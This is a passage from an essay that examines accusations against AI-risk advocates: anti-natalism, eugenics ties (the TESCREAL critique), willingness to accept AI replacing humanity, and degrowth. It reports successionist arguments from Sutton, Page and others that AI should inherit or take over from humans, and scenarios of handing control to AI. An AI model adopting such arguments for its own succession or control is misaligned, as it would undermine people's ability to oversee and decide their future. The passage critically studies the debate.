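Anti-natalists can reply that a war is bad because of the killing. Parfit removed the killing from the example in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017). Suppose we could all live for a thousand years, but only by giving up the ability to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and history ends when the last of them dies. This matches Knight's motto almost exactly. Parfit thought that even then the end of humanity would probably be "very much worse" than its survival. He found the pessimists' view fairly plausible for earlier centuries, when most lives held so much suffering, but he thought our successors could prevent most of that suffering.

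Parfit took seriously the objection that if nobody is ever born, nobody is worse off, and it is hard to see how something can be bad when it is bad for no one. He answered with the case of Clare, who can conceive a child now who will live to 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to 80. Most of us think she should wait. Yet if she does not, the first child, whose life would be well worth living, could not complain, because waiting would have meant that child never existed. So an outcome can be worse without being worse for anybody, which defeats the strict form of the objection. But because Clare has one child either way, the case does not prove that adding happy people makes the world better. Parfit said that some people reasonably doubt this, and he called such questions the hardest.

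Most of the public seem to reason as Parfit predicted. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States for *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Respondents wanted to prevent extinction, but they did not generally think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors. Schubert and colleagues attribute this largely to people's focus on the immediate deaths. More respondents thought extinction uniquely bad when they were asked to consider the long-term consequences, or told that the future lost would have been a utopia. Philosophers who follow Parfit therefore give more weight to unborn people than most of the public do.

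### Bostrom's numbers

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to estimate how many lives are at stake. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and asked how many people an advanced civilisation could support there. One estimate assumes that it would run human minds on computers:

- The supercluster has about 10^13 stars (ten trillion).
- Machines powered by one star could perform about 10^42 operations per second.
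- Simulating one human mind would take about 10^17 operations per second.

Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 10^38 minds running at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10^38 possible lives, or very roughly 10^29 per second. Bostrom also gives a version without computer minds, in which each star supports ten billion biological people. That makes 10^23 people at a time, and more than ten trillion possible lives lost per second.

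He took the computing figures from speculative engineering and said their exact size did not matter as long as they were huge. He also assumed that the lives would be worth living. At this point in the argument he sounds like an accelerationist, because bringing the future forward by one second appears to do more good than any charity.

But Bostrom then recommends caution, summing up the utilitarian's task as "Minimize existential risk!" Galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it, while extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth about as much as avoiding that delay. Any delay that governments might impose on AI would be tiny by comparison.

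Benatar and Bostrom disagree about whether it is bad that other planets are empty. Benatar thinks it isn't, because nobody is there to be deprived. Bostrom counts every person who could have lived there as a loss. An anti-natalist who accepted Bostrom's estimate of how many people could live in space would have to regard settling it as a disaster on the same scale, with 10^38 new harms every century. Someone who gives Bostrom's argument as the reason for slowing AI is therefore very unlikely to be an anti-natalist. The White House adviser who complained that effective altruists care too much about "future hypothetical people" understood longtermism better than critics who accuse longtermists of wanting no more people.

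In Bostrom's argument, so many future lives are at stake that the number of births in the next few decades matters mainly through its effect on humanity's chances of survival. The argument therefore doesn't imply that people should have large families, and a longtermist could consistently want a smaller population for the next century because it seemed safer. William MacAskill leans toward more births in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He worries that falling birth rates could slow technological progress, and he describes raising children as one way of doing good. He also says nobody should scold people who choose not to have children, and governments should not restrict contraception or ban abortion.

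### The people already here

Many AI-risk advocates never use arguments about future generations. The 2023 statement on extinction doesn't mention future generations. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he objected to gambling with "our lives". In his 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky described the grief of watching a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking she would not get the chance to grow up.

People can warn about AI without holding any view on how many people should be born. A one in ten chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million deaths on average, and someone who gave no weight to the unborn could still think that worth preventing. The philosopher David Benatar, who argues that having children is wrong, could agree, since he thinks lives already under way may be worth continuing.

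Bostrom considered the same position in the last part of his paper. If we count only the six billion people alive in 2003, sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of them, or 240 billion years of life in total. He called this a large disaster, but comparable to world poverty and disease. He added a point that favours the accelerationists. If there is even a small chance that new technology could give living people enormously longer and better lives, then with each year of delay more people die of old age before it arrives. Someone who cares only about the living must weigh those deaths against the risk of extinction. Bostrom is more willing to wait because he also cares about the unborn.

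### Suffering-focused ethics

The best evidence for the accusation is a minority within effective altruism with suffering-focused views. They think that preventing suffering, especially the worst kinds, should come before creating happiness. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that the extreme version of this view, in which only reducing suffering matters, implies that a ruler who could kill everyone instantly and painlessly ought to do it.

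The Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering, two of the main organisations that work from such concerns, study what they call s-risks. These are futures that contain suffering on an enormous scale, for example because AI systems torture simulated minds to carry out a threat. In 2018 Lukas Gloor, a researcher at what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, concluded that preventing extinction was unlikely to be good on views like these, since the survivors might spread suffering through space. This conclusion is much closer to Benatar's position than to Bostrom's. Gloor did not conclude that anyone should try to cause extinction, and he stressed cooperation with people who want humanity to survive.

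Magnus Vinding, who co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, has argued that even people who want to minimise suffering should doubt that campaigning against births is a good way to do so. If only the most compassionate people stopped having children, for instance, less compassionate people would raise the next generation. Vinding also counts animals, and possibly future digital minds, so human births account for a small part of the suffering that concerns him.

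Critics have some reason to ask whether everyone in this group speaks freely. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who once worked for the same organisation as Gloor, published extracts from guidelines that effective altruists wrote for discussing such futures in print. The guidelines encouraged writers to focus on practical ways of reducing s-risks and to avoid leaving readers with thoughts of causing extinction. Knutsson thought they discouraged honest discussion. They are evidence that some people in the movement were careful about how pessimistic they sounded, but also that its leaders feared the idea of deliberate extinction and did not want it to spread.

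A person who secretly thought extinction would be a relief would be unlikely to join a campaign to prevent it. The suffering-focused groups have their own reasons to fear AI. A hostile AI that killed everyone might go on to fill space with suffering minds, so human extinction would not solve the problem as they see it.

### Abortion, animals and family size

The White House memo listed abortion and veganism among effective altruism's alarming features. Ord wrote about abortion in "The Scourge" (2008), where he observed that more than half of all embryos die naturally, most before anyone knows of the pregnancy. He argued that if an embryo mattered as much as an adult, this would be one of the greatest catastrophes of our time, yet hardly anybody treats it as one. He offered this as a reason to doubt that embryos have full moral status. Someone can accept this argument and still want any number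 of children.

Animal suffering provides a more direct argument for having fewer people. Most people eat meat, and much of it comes from animals that live badly on factory farms. In "The Meat Eater Problem" (2022), the philosopher Michael Plant described a conflict between two common beliefs, that it is wrong to eat meat because of the suffering involved and that it is good to save a stranger's life. If each person saved will eat hundreds or thousands of animals, that suffering casts doubt on the second belief. Benatar has made a similar case for having no children, based on the harm that people do to animals and to each other. Effective altruists discuss this problem openly, but the argument would no longer apply if people stopped eating factory-farmed meat.

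The effective altruism movement's spending is mostly evidence that it does not want fewer people to be born. Its best-known recommendation is to buy bed nets that protect people from malaria, and most of the lives they save are those of children under five. Donors who wanted fewer humans would have had little reason to choose that cause. An accuser could reply that parents tend to have fewer children once they expect them to survive, and that effective altruists have also backed family planning. For example, a charity incubator in the movement helped to start Family Empowerment Media in 2020, which broadcasts radio programmes about contraception in Nigeria. Its stated aims are to prevent deaths in childbirth and help women to choose when they become pregnant. A campaigner for a smaller population might well fund the same programmes, so this support is weaker evidence of the movement's motives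 than the bed nets are. Jaan Tallinn, one of the largest donors to work on AI risk, reportedly gave almost half a million dollars in 2022 to a foundation whose founders campaign for bigger families. Musk, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, says that people are having too few children.

Some effective altruists have hesitated to become parents because of the cost. Julia Wise, a social worker who became one of the movement's best-known writers, once decided against having children because the money could save other people's lives. The decision made her miserable, and she reversed it. Effective altruists often reason this way, and there could be fewer births if many people acted on that reasoning. But she never suggested that being born would harm a child, or that the world had too many people.

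The number of children effective altruists have is weak evidence of whether they think fewer people should be born. In the movement's own surveys, the typical respondent is in their late twenties and has a degree, and such people tend to have few children yet, whatever they believe. Researchers would need to compare them with other graduates of the same age and ask how many children they want and why. They would also need to survey AI-risk advocates outside the movement, whose views on birth are mostly unknown. Even a large difference would be hard to interpret, because a person who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years has a reason to put off having a baby without thinking there is anything wrong with being born.

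## Would people who warn about AI let humanity be replaced?

Bostrom's larger estimate of the lives that space could support, 10^38 per century, was for minds running on computers. Someone who wants a universe full of happy minds might not care whether any of them are human. Critics on the left have accused much of Silicon Valley, including the people there who warn about AI, of this indifference.

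### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series of articles on modern eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* They published the full argument in *First Monday* in 2024 as "The TESCREAL Bundle". Jaiswal (2025) traces the bundle from the nineteenth century to the present in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

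Gebru and Torres begin their account with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who founded eugenics. His followers tried to improve the human population by encouraging some people to have children and stopping others. Gebru and Torres say a second wave of eugenics began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation. They count transhumanism as part of this wave. They argue that the other six movements share transhumanism's ancestry, many of its members, its expectation of either paradise or doom, and its preoccupation with intelligence. Billionaires sympathetic to these movements then put large sums into artificial general intelligence (AGI).

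Gebru and Torres conclude that the race to build AGI continues the eugenicists' project. They also conclude that nobody can make AGI safe, because nobody can write proper tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. They want researchers to build systems with a defined purpose instead.

The point about testing is an engineering argument, and it doesn't depend on whether Galton influenced anyone at the AI companies. Engineers can't test every use of an ordinary computer either, so Gebru and Torres need a reason to think a general AI is worse. AI-risk advocates could supply one, since they fear systems that pursue their own goals.

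### Shared people and shared beliefs

The movements did share people. Globaia's guide to the paper lists both Bostrom and Yudkowsky as active extropians in the 1990s. Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, adds that Yudkowsky posted about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before Ord and MacAskill gave their movement that name. Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006 and active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009.

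Some of these people also helped start the race they now want to stop. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in AGI and had helped DeepMind find funding. This is good evidence that the movements' ideas mattered in the early years. Those ideas explain less about the race today, when investors expect a profit and Chinese companies are competing.

People who share a history can still believe very different things. Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Gebru and Torres's label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and Andreessen, who thinks delay will kill people. Brennan grants that the two men share assumptions, for example that human minds are not unique and that our descendants should spread to the stars, but says a medieval peasant would likewise notice that Republicans and Democrats have a lot in common. Torres tends to write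 as if anyone who holds one of the label's seven beliefs holds them all, but plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

The list of funders also groups together people who disagree about AI. Jaiswal's summary names Thiel, Musk, Tallinn and Andreessen as sympathisers, but Thiel calls Yudkowsky a legionnaire of the Antichrist, and Tallinn funds work on the dangers that Andreessen dismisses. Being on the list therefore doesn't show whether someone wants AI sooner, later or never.

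Gebru and Torres had partly anticipated this objection, writing that the ideologies drive the race even though not everyone working on AGI subscribes to them. Torres has since offered a simpler definition, in a post reproduced in Torres (2026), *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, where TESCREAL is "just a name" for Silicon Valley's dominant worldview and a TESCREAList is anyone who accepts it. This definition is easier to defend, but an accuser who uses it has to show that a particular person accepts the worldview, and old friendships and mailing lists are not enough to show that.

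Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned science writer, attacks the same worldview on different grounds in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that uploading minds, settling the galaxy and living forever are mostly bad science, and that these ideas appeal to rich men by turning every problem into one that technology can solve. If Becker is right, Bostrom's 10^38 lives are a fantasy, and nobody should give up anything for them. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who once edited a book on global catastrophes with Bostrom, takes the other side. His argument that extinction would remove every later choice would be just as strong if people never left the earth.

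### The eugenics charge

The claimed descent from eugenics is traced mainly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The University of Fribourg notes that he was also the first head of UNESCO, a founding member of the World Wildlife Fund and the first president of the British Humanist Association. If Huxley's eugenics discredits everything he helped to start, it also discredits wildlife conservation and organised humanism.

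Gebru and Torres have better evidence about attitudes. Globaia's guide mentions messages from 1996 in which leading extropians ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom wrote a notorious one, which he repudiated in 2023. The guide also describes PELTIV, a score that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested to measure people's likely value to its cause. Carla Cremer, a former member of the movement, said that a candidate with an average IQ of 100 would lose points. People who worked on AI scored highest, while those who worked on poverty or climate scored low. Eugenicists also ranked people by IQ, and it is reasonable to find the Centre's scoring of its contacts ugly, but the Centre was not deciding who could have children.

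Bostrom's 2002 discussion of "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children than others, is also weaker evidence than it looks. He listed these pressures among the existential risks, but said in the same passage that human evolution was probably too slow for them to matter before other developments overtook it.

The two waves differ most in their use of force. Governments inspired by the first eugenicists sterilised hundreds of thousands of people against their will, while transhumanists say that enhancement should be a free choice. Their critics reply that people's free choices can put pressure on others. If most parents selected embryos for intelligence, the rest might feel obliged to do the same, and disabled people might find others less willing to accommodate them. This is a serious objection to transhumanism, but many people who worry about AI would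 agree with it. The Catholic Church, for example, opposes embryo selection and takes fears for humanity's survival seriously.

### Yudkowsky, Soares and the posthuman future

Torres's most specific charge is against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded under another name. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the two ask governments to stop the race to superintelligence. Torres replied in Truthdig in October 2025, in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, that they "don't actually care about whether our species goes extinct". According to Torres, the pair object only to a superintelligence that nobody can control, and kept from their readers that they would welcome posthumans in our place if they could control it.

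Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence eventually, and they have said so publicly. A 2024 report from their institute, which Torres quotes, says that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic" and that people should build them "only once we know how to do so safely". Soares titled a 2022 essay "Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient". Torres thinks the title of their book is dishonest because it omits the words "in the near future". But in the introduction, Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques".

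Torres has stronger evidence from Yudkowsky's recorded conversations. Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he did not mind the thought of a better organism replacing him: "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." He told Daniel Faggella, who wants humanity to create a worthy successor, that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. He added that nobody faces this choice. Most people would still answer differently, and Torres is right that Yudkowsky would accept humanity's replacement in an extreme case.

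In another conversation, Yudkowsky questioned whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children once enhanced ones were possible, and compared it to deliberately having a "crippled child". Disabled people have good reason to object to that. He also pictured a happy future of "beings of light" living in computers, with the earth left empty as a park. Torres takes this as a wish to eliminate our species. Yudkowsky seems to have imagined people moving into the computers, since in the same conversation he saw a case for letting anyone alive choose "eternal youth and no brain upgrades".

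Torres makes a distinction that helps explain the disagreement. In "terminal extinction" our species dies out, and in "final extinction" it also leaves no posthuman descendants. Torres says that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction. If everyone alive chose to become something else, our species would end without anyone dying, and Yudkowsky would probably call that a success.

Philosophers disagree about whether replacing humanity would be a loss. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) describes the main positions on extinction. On what Torres calls equivalence views, how bad extinction is depends entirely on how it comes about, so a replacement that everyone freely chose would not be wrong. On "further-loss" views, the end of humanity is also bad because of what disappears with it. Someone might think, for instance, that no cleverer being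 could replace human families or human music.

Torres doubts that the choice would stay free. The article on successionism separates people who want posthumans to live alongside us from people who want them to replace us, but argues that coexistence could not last because ordinary humans would be no use to posthumans and would consume resources they wanted. Torres applies this argument to Dario Amodei, who has written that digital minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations" and that they also carry risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Without such a statement, Torres is predicting where Amodei's hopes would lead, and Amodei could sincerely expect a different result.

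The forecast is plausible, and AI-risk advocates make much the same one about superintelligence. Carl Shulman and Bostrom gave a partial answer in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021). They imagined digital minds that get far more wellbeing than people do from the same resources. Giving those minds 99.99% of all resources would satisfy a utilitarian almost completely, and the remaining 0.01% could still make every human very rich because the economy would be so large. A posthuman civilisation could therefore keep humanity going with a tiny share of its resources, though somebody would still have to make sure that it wanted to.

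Yudkowsky's older writing is some evidence that he doesn't want humanity to be replaced. In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), he proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more and "had grown up farther together". In "Amputation of Destiny" (2008), he complained that the godlike machines in Iain M. Banks's novels leave the human characters with too small a part in their own story, which someone indifferent to humans would have no reason to mind. Torres could fairly reply that the 2004 proposal lets a machine decide what wiser versions of us would want, and that it might decide we would want to be something other than human.

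Torres, Yudkowsky and Soares would all halt the race to build superintelligence, so for now they want nearly the same policy. Torres would make the ban permanent, on the view that nobody will ever be able to control a system that keeps rewriting itself. Yudkowsky and Soares would lift it once somebody knew how to build superintelligence safely, and they hope that people with enhanced intelligence might work out how. Governments negotiating a treaty would have to choose between these positions when deciding how the treaty could end.

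### The people who welcome a successor

Yudkowsky's answer to Faggella concerned a choice he thinks nobody will face, whereas successionists think replacement is acceptable or good in the world as it is. Torres quotes *Vox* journalist Sigal Samuel, who says successionists see AI as "our rightful heir" and think it wrong even to align it with human values. They therefore disagree with nearly everyone who works on AI safety, since the field's main goal is to align AI.

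The most eminent of them is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for success). In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he urged people to embrace and prepare for the succession. He defended this on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, arguing that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power and resources over time. He concluded that AI, or people enhanced by it, will inevitably take over.

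The first premise is weaker than it sounds, because rival governments have sometimes agreed to limit a technology. Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good. Death is inevitable, and people still see doctors to delay it. Sutton needs a separate argument that the successors would be worth having, but he mostly asks readers to think of them as our offspring.

Larry Page, who co-founded Google, reportedly took a similar view in an argument with Musk at a party in the 2010s. Musk says he warned that AI might wipe out humanity, and Page called him a "speciesist", someone who favours his own species for no good reason. Musk says he replied that he was on the side of humans. He has often given the quarrel as one of his reasons for helping to start OpenAI. Page has said little about it in public, but the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard them argue, gives a similar account in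 *Life 3.0* (2017) and remembers Page defending digital life as the natural next step in cosmic evolution.

Musk later used some of the same language when he wrote, on 5 October 2026, that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that the psychologist Gary Marcus took Musk to mean that he was ready to replace humans with machines, and that Dean Ball of OpenAI read the post similarly. The post is ambiguous, since a computer keeps its bootloader after it starts. But in 2014 Musk had written that he hoped we were not just the bootloader for a digital superintelligence. He had joined the call for a slowdown only weeks before the 2026 post, so he is probably the accusers' best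 example of an advocate who might accept replacement.

Torres recounts that in 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, then said yes, adding that he wanted people to transform themselves radically.

Most defenders of succession want AI to move faster, or at least oppose attempts to slow it. Sutton compares calls to control AI with calls to control people. The founders of e/acc, who profess no special loyalty to biological life, want unrestricted growth. Ben Goertzel, who accused Coxon of following an effective altruist playbook, wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, and Gebru and Torres cite his aim of creating "transhuman AGI". Faggella, an exception, wants governments to coordinate before anyone builds AGI, because a careless race might produce a successor that wasn't worth having. A successionist can be cautious for that reason,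 but people who think machines deserve to replace humanity have no need to slow down for humanity's sake.

### Handing over control

In November 2026 Williams accused effective altruism of being willing to hand the future to AI. This is a milder charge than wanting extinction, because people can lose control of the future and still live comfortably. But AI-risk advocates usually count a permanent loss of control as a catastrophe alongside extinction, so an advocate who would give up control on purpose needs to explain the apparent contradiction.

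Some of them would. Torres describes "AI 2040", a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, as one in which people willingly hand power to trustworthy AIs once researchers have solved alignment. Alexander supports its "Plan A", which would give scientists time to solve alignment first. In his open letter to Pinker, he said that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". He was arguing for a slower route to a future he thinks people would enjoy, though Torres calls this a form of support for extinction. A better objection is that almost nobody has asked the public. No government has yet won an election by promising to let AI run the world, and Torres thinks the vast majority of people don't want that.

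Others at the AI companies seem to accept the idea without liking it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a man at one of the large labs who expected a superintelligence to rule everyone permanently. He said this was "not my preferred outcome", but much better than everyone dying, which he feared most. His view was fatalistic, since he thought nobody could stop superintelligence now, and a campaigner for a pause would want to change his forecast more than his values.

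Effective altruism does contain ideas that could lead to a handover. Like Page, its members often reject favouritism towards our own species, in their case when arguing for the welfare of farm animals. Caring about another species' suffering is very different from wanting it to take over, but a strict utilitarian who believes that AIs can be happy could more easily come to want that. Today's eight billion people make up less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth of Bostrom's 10^38 minds. Someone who valued only total happiness would hardly care whether any of those minds were human, as long as they were happy. Hendrycks fears that people who think this way might gamble with our extinction.

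The same arithmetic can also make a utilitarian more cautious. An AI that killed everyone might feel nothing, and then the universe would contain no happiness. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that once humanity was safe from extinction, it should spend a long time, perhaps centuries, deciding what future it wanted before doing anything irreversible. He called this the "long reflection". Ord didn't rule out a posthuman future at the end of it, so a humanist who wants our species to last forever would still object. But he wanted people to make the decision themselves, and a company that handed control to its own AI in the next few years would take that decision away from them.

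## Do people who warn about AI want to end economic growth?

Some writers openly want to end economic growth. In *Defending degrowth is not Malthusian*, the ecological economist Kallis (2019) writes that "we want to end growth" because he thinks it is ruining nature and society. If Andreessen is right to treat "de-growth" and "existential risk" as one campaign, people who warn about AI should want much the same things as Kallis.

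### What degrowth would shrink

The anthropologist Jason Hickel is probably the best-known advocate of degrowth. In *What does degrowth mean?* (2021), he says degrowth aims to reduce "throughput", the energy and materials an economy consumes, rather than gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces. But he accepts that GDP would probably grow more slowly or fall.

Hickel would scale down SUVs, weapons, beef, advertising and products designed to wear out quickly. In *Degrowth can work* (2022), Hickel, Kallis and colleagues add fossil fuels, fast fashion and aviation. They would expand health care, education, public transport and renewable energy. They propose a shorter working week and a job guarantee to prevent unemployment, and would fund public services partly by taxing wealth and polluting industries.

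All this applies to rich countries, which Hickel holds responsible for 92% of carbon dioxide emissions beyond the safe limit. He thinks many poor countries need to use more energy and materials, and he and his colleagues would cancel debts those countries can't pay.

The Japanese philosopher Kohei Saito goes further in *Slow Down*, which sold about half a million copies in Japan. The book concludes that "degrowth communism" is humanity's only remaining hope of surviving the climate crisis and building a just society (quoted in Dorling 2024, *Degrowth is possible*). His publisher, Penguin Random House, says he wants to end mass production and mass consumption, shorten working hours, and put essential work ahead of profit. According to Georgetown Global Dialogues' *Degrowth as a Global Imperative*, he also wants workers to have more control over production and blames "old Marxist dogmas" for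 the damage the Soviet bloc did to nature.

Degrowth authors have said little about population. Kallis complains that people on his own side called him "a baby-killer and a Malthusian". He replies that Malthus wanted more people and more production, and opposed birth control because it would make people less industrious. Kallis wants societies to choose their own limits, such as burning less coal.

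For a fuller list of demands, Fitzpatrick, Parrique and Cosme (2022), in *Exploring degrowth policy proposals*, searched the literature from 2005 to 2020. They found 1,166 texts on degrowth, of which 446 made specific proposals, and counted 530 proposals in all. The ten policies that came up most often were:

1. a universal basic income
2. shorter working hours
3. guaranteed jobs at a living wage
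4. a maximum income
5. falling caps on resource use and emissions
6. not-for-profit cooperatives
7. forums in which citizens deliberate
8. common ownership of shared resources
9. ecovillages
10. housing cooperatives

The population proposals would give women control over whether they have children and end policies that encourage births. Their stated aim is a stable population, which is much milder than what Linkola or Knight wanted.

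A few degrowth proposals resemble calls to restrain AI. Some degrowth authors want regular audits in which citizens decide whether to introduce a new technology, and a moratorium on potentially dangerous kinds of geoengineering and genetic engineering. Like many AI-risk advocates, they believe an invention needs public permission. The two groups differ on the rest of the economy, where some degrowth authors also call for moratoria on new roads, airports and power plants.

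### How good is the case for degrowth?

Fitzpatrick and his co-authors support degrowth, but they complain that many writers mention a policy without explaining how it would work. They call this "policy dropping". For example, writers often mention ecological reparations without saying who would pay or how much.

Savin and van den Bergh's *Reviewing studies of degrowth* (2024) is much harsher. It examines 561 academic studies with "degrowth" or "postgrowth" in the title. Only 17 used a formal model, 31 analysed quantitative data and 23 analysed qualitative data, usually interviews. It classifies the rest, almost 90%, as opinion. Many interview studies had tiny samples, such as six urban planners in one Swedish town. Other studies treated an unplanned slump, like Cuba's after the Soviet collapse, as an experiment in degrowth. Few studies looked at public support, and most of those concluded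 that degrowth was politically infeasible.

"Opinion" is a harsh label for all the work that fell short of Savin and van den Bergh's standard. They did not count literature reviews as data analysis, so even a careful survey of a thousand texts would fall short, as would any work of philosophy. They also left out books. But Hickel and his colleagues are asking governments to redesign whole economies, and that requires better evidence than a few interviews.

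Degrowth authors attribute motives to their critics too. According to Parrique, Kallis called the review "a bad-faith hit piece". Parrique thinks its method has three main flaws, including how it chose its sample. Hickel similarly says that most people who compare degrowth to the Covid recession intend to mislead. Some critics may simply think that a planned fall in output would hurt people in much the same way as an unplanned one. The economist Andrew McAfee had that in mind when he called degrowth a "centrally planned recession". In *Defining degrowth*, Parrique (2025) blames unclear definitions for this and several other descriptions.

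The main economic objection to shrinking the economy is that rich countries can reduce environmental damage while still growing. Britain roughly halved the greenhouse gas emissions from its own territory between 1990 and 2022 while its economy grew by almost 80%. Some polluting production moved abroad, but emissions also fell because power stations stopped burning coal. If a country can cut emissions while growing, shrinking its economy costs people income for little benefit.

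Hickel agrees that emissions can fall while GDP rises, but argues that they can't fall fast enough to meet climate targets if rich economies keep growing at their usual rates, because growth adds to the energy that renewables must supply. He also says that no country has achieved a lasting reduction in material use while its economy grew.

Savin and van den Bergh point out that governments can set a strict cap on emissions and let the economy adjust without settling this argument first. Under the cap, output will fall if Hickel is right and keep rising if the optimists are. A cap might also win more votes than a promise of lower consumption. Hickel and his colleagues admit that parties with degrowth ideas have done poorly in elections.

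The effect on poor countries is a harder problem. Bangladesh earns more than four fifths of its export income from clothes, and degrowth would shrink fast fashion. Hickel wants rich countries to pay fairer prices for imports, which he thinks would let poor countries build the economies they choose. That might work over decades, but higher prices wouldn't help workers whose factories had stopped getting orders.

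### What AI-risk writers have said about growth

Nick Bostrom would count a permanent end to growth as a disaster. His paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) lists four kinds of existential catastrophe. The second, after extinction, is "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never fully develops its technology. In 2002, he had already proposed that societies slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, particularly those that protect us from the dangerous ones.

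In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argues that giving up new technology for good would destroy most of humanity's potential. He has since become less sure that faster progress is good in itself. In "On the Value of Advancing Progress" (2024), he asks what would happen if every future advance came a year early. If an asteroid were going to end our history on a fixed date, people would gain an extra year at the highest standard of living. If a future technology were going to end it, the end would also come a year early, cancelling the gain. Ord concludes that we should pay more attention to which kinds of progress we speed up. A critic could fairly call him lukewarm about growth in general, though his reason is fear of extinction.

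The most useful text for the accusers is a 2013 LessWrong post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, "Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?" FAI stands for "friendly AI", his term at the time for a superintelligence that would be good for people. He suspected the answer was yes, because a richer world would put more money and computers into AI, while making it safe would still take years of thought. He therefore felt uneasy about publishing his own ideas for raising growth.

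The rest of the post makes Yudkowsky a poor match for Kallis. He wrote that he had grown up believing that growth was one of the main reasons life had improved since the Middle Ages. He still saw growth that way, apart from its effect on AI, and had little patience with people who protested against nuclear power. He said that trying to slow the world economy would be a poor use of anyone's effort. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) he criticised Japan's central bank for printing too little money, which he believed had cost the country trillions of dollars in lost growth.

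Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to Andreessen's manifesto in "My Techno-Optimism" (2023). He agreed that technology has made human life far better and that delaying it usually does great harm, but he treated superintelligent AI as an exception because it could displace humans. He proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" stands for "defensive", among other things. It means accelerating technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software.

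A year later Buterin wrote that if milder measures failed, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two to allow time to prepare defences. He meant industrial-scale hardware, not laptops. A cut that deep would do enormous economic damage, as his accusers would point out, but they would be wrong about his purpose, since he has no wish to limit how rich people eventually become.

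### What effective altruists have paid for

In March 2025, the movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, announced an Abundance and Growth Fund that would spend at least $120 million over three years to speed up economic growth and lower the cost of living. The fund supports work on scientific research, housing, energy and infrastructure.

It had already backed housing for about a decade. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, says it was the first big funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which wants cities to allow more building. The funder's grants went to groups such as YIMBY Action and YIMBY Law. By contrast, some of the degrowth proposals that Fitzpatrick and his co-authors collected would cap the number and size of homes or ban new detached houses.

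Effective altruists have also argued that their movement should spend more on economic growth. In "Growth and the case against randomista development" (2020), Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead wrote that research and advocacy for growth in poor countries could do more good than the health programmes the movement usually funds. As evidence, they cited the economic growth of China and its neighbours, which has lifted more people out of poverty than any health charity has.

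A funder that secretly wanted to end growth would be unlikely to make these grants. The grants are weaker evidence about the motives of AI-risk advocates outside the movement, some of whom distrust it and take none of its money. Critics can still make the narrower complaint that the same donors fund both efforts to raise growth and efforts to slow AI, which may become the largest source of growth.

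### Jones's model

A person who values growth highly can still have good reason to stop AI. The Stanford economist Charles Jones works out when in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines an AI that makes everyone 10% richer for each year it runs but has some chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it.

Suppose society runs AI for *T* years. Consumption per person grows from *c*₀ to *c*₀*e*^(*gT*), where *g* is the growth rate, and the chance that humanity survives is *e*^(−*δT*), where *δ* is the yearly risk. One more year brings a gain of *g* but also a chance *δ* that everyone dies, which is an expected loss of *δ* times the value of life. Society should therefore keep running AI until the value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption, equals *g*/*δ*.

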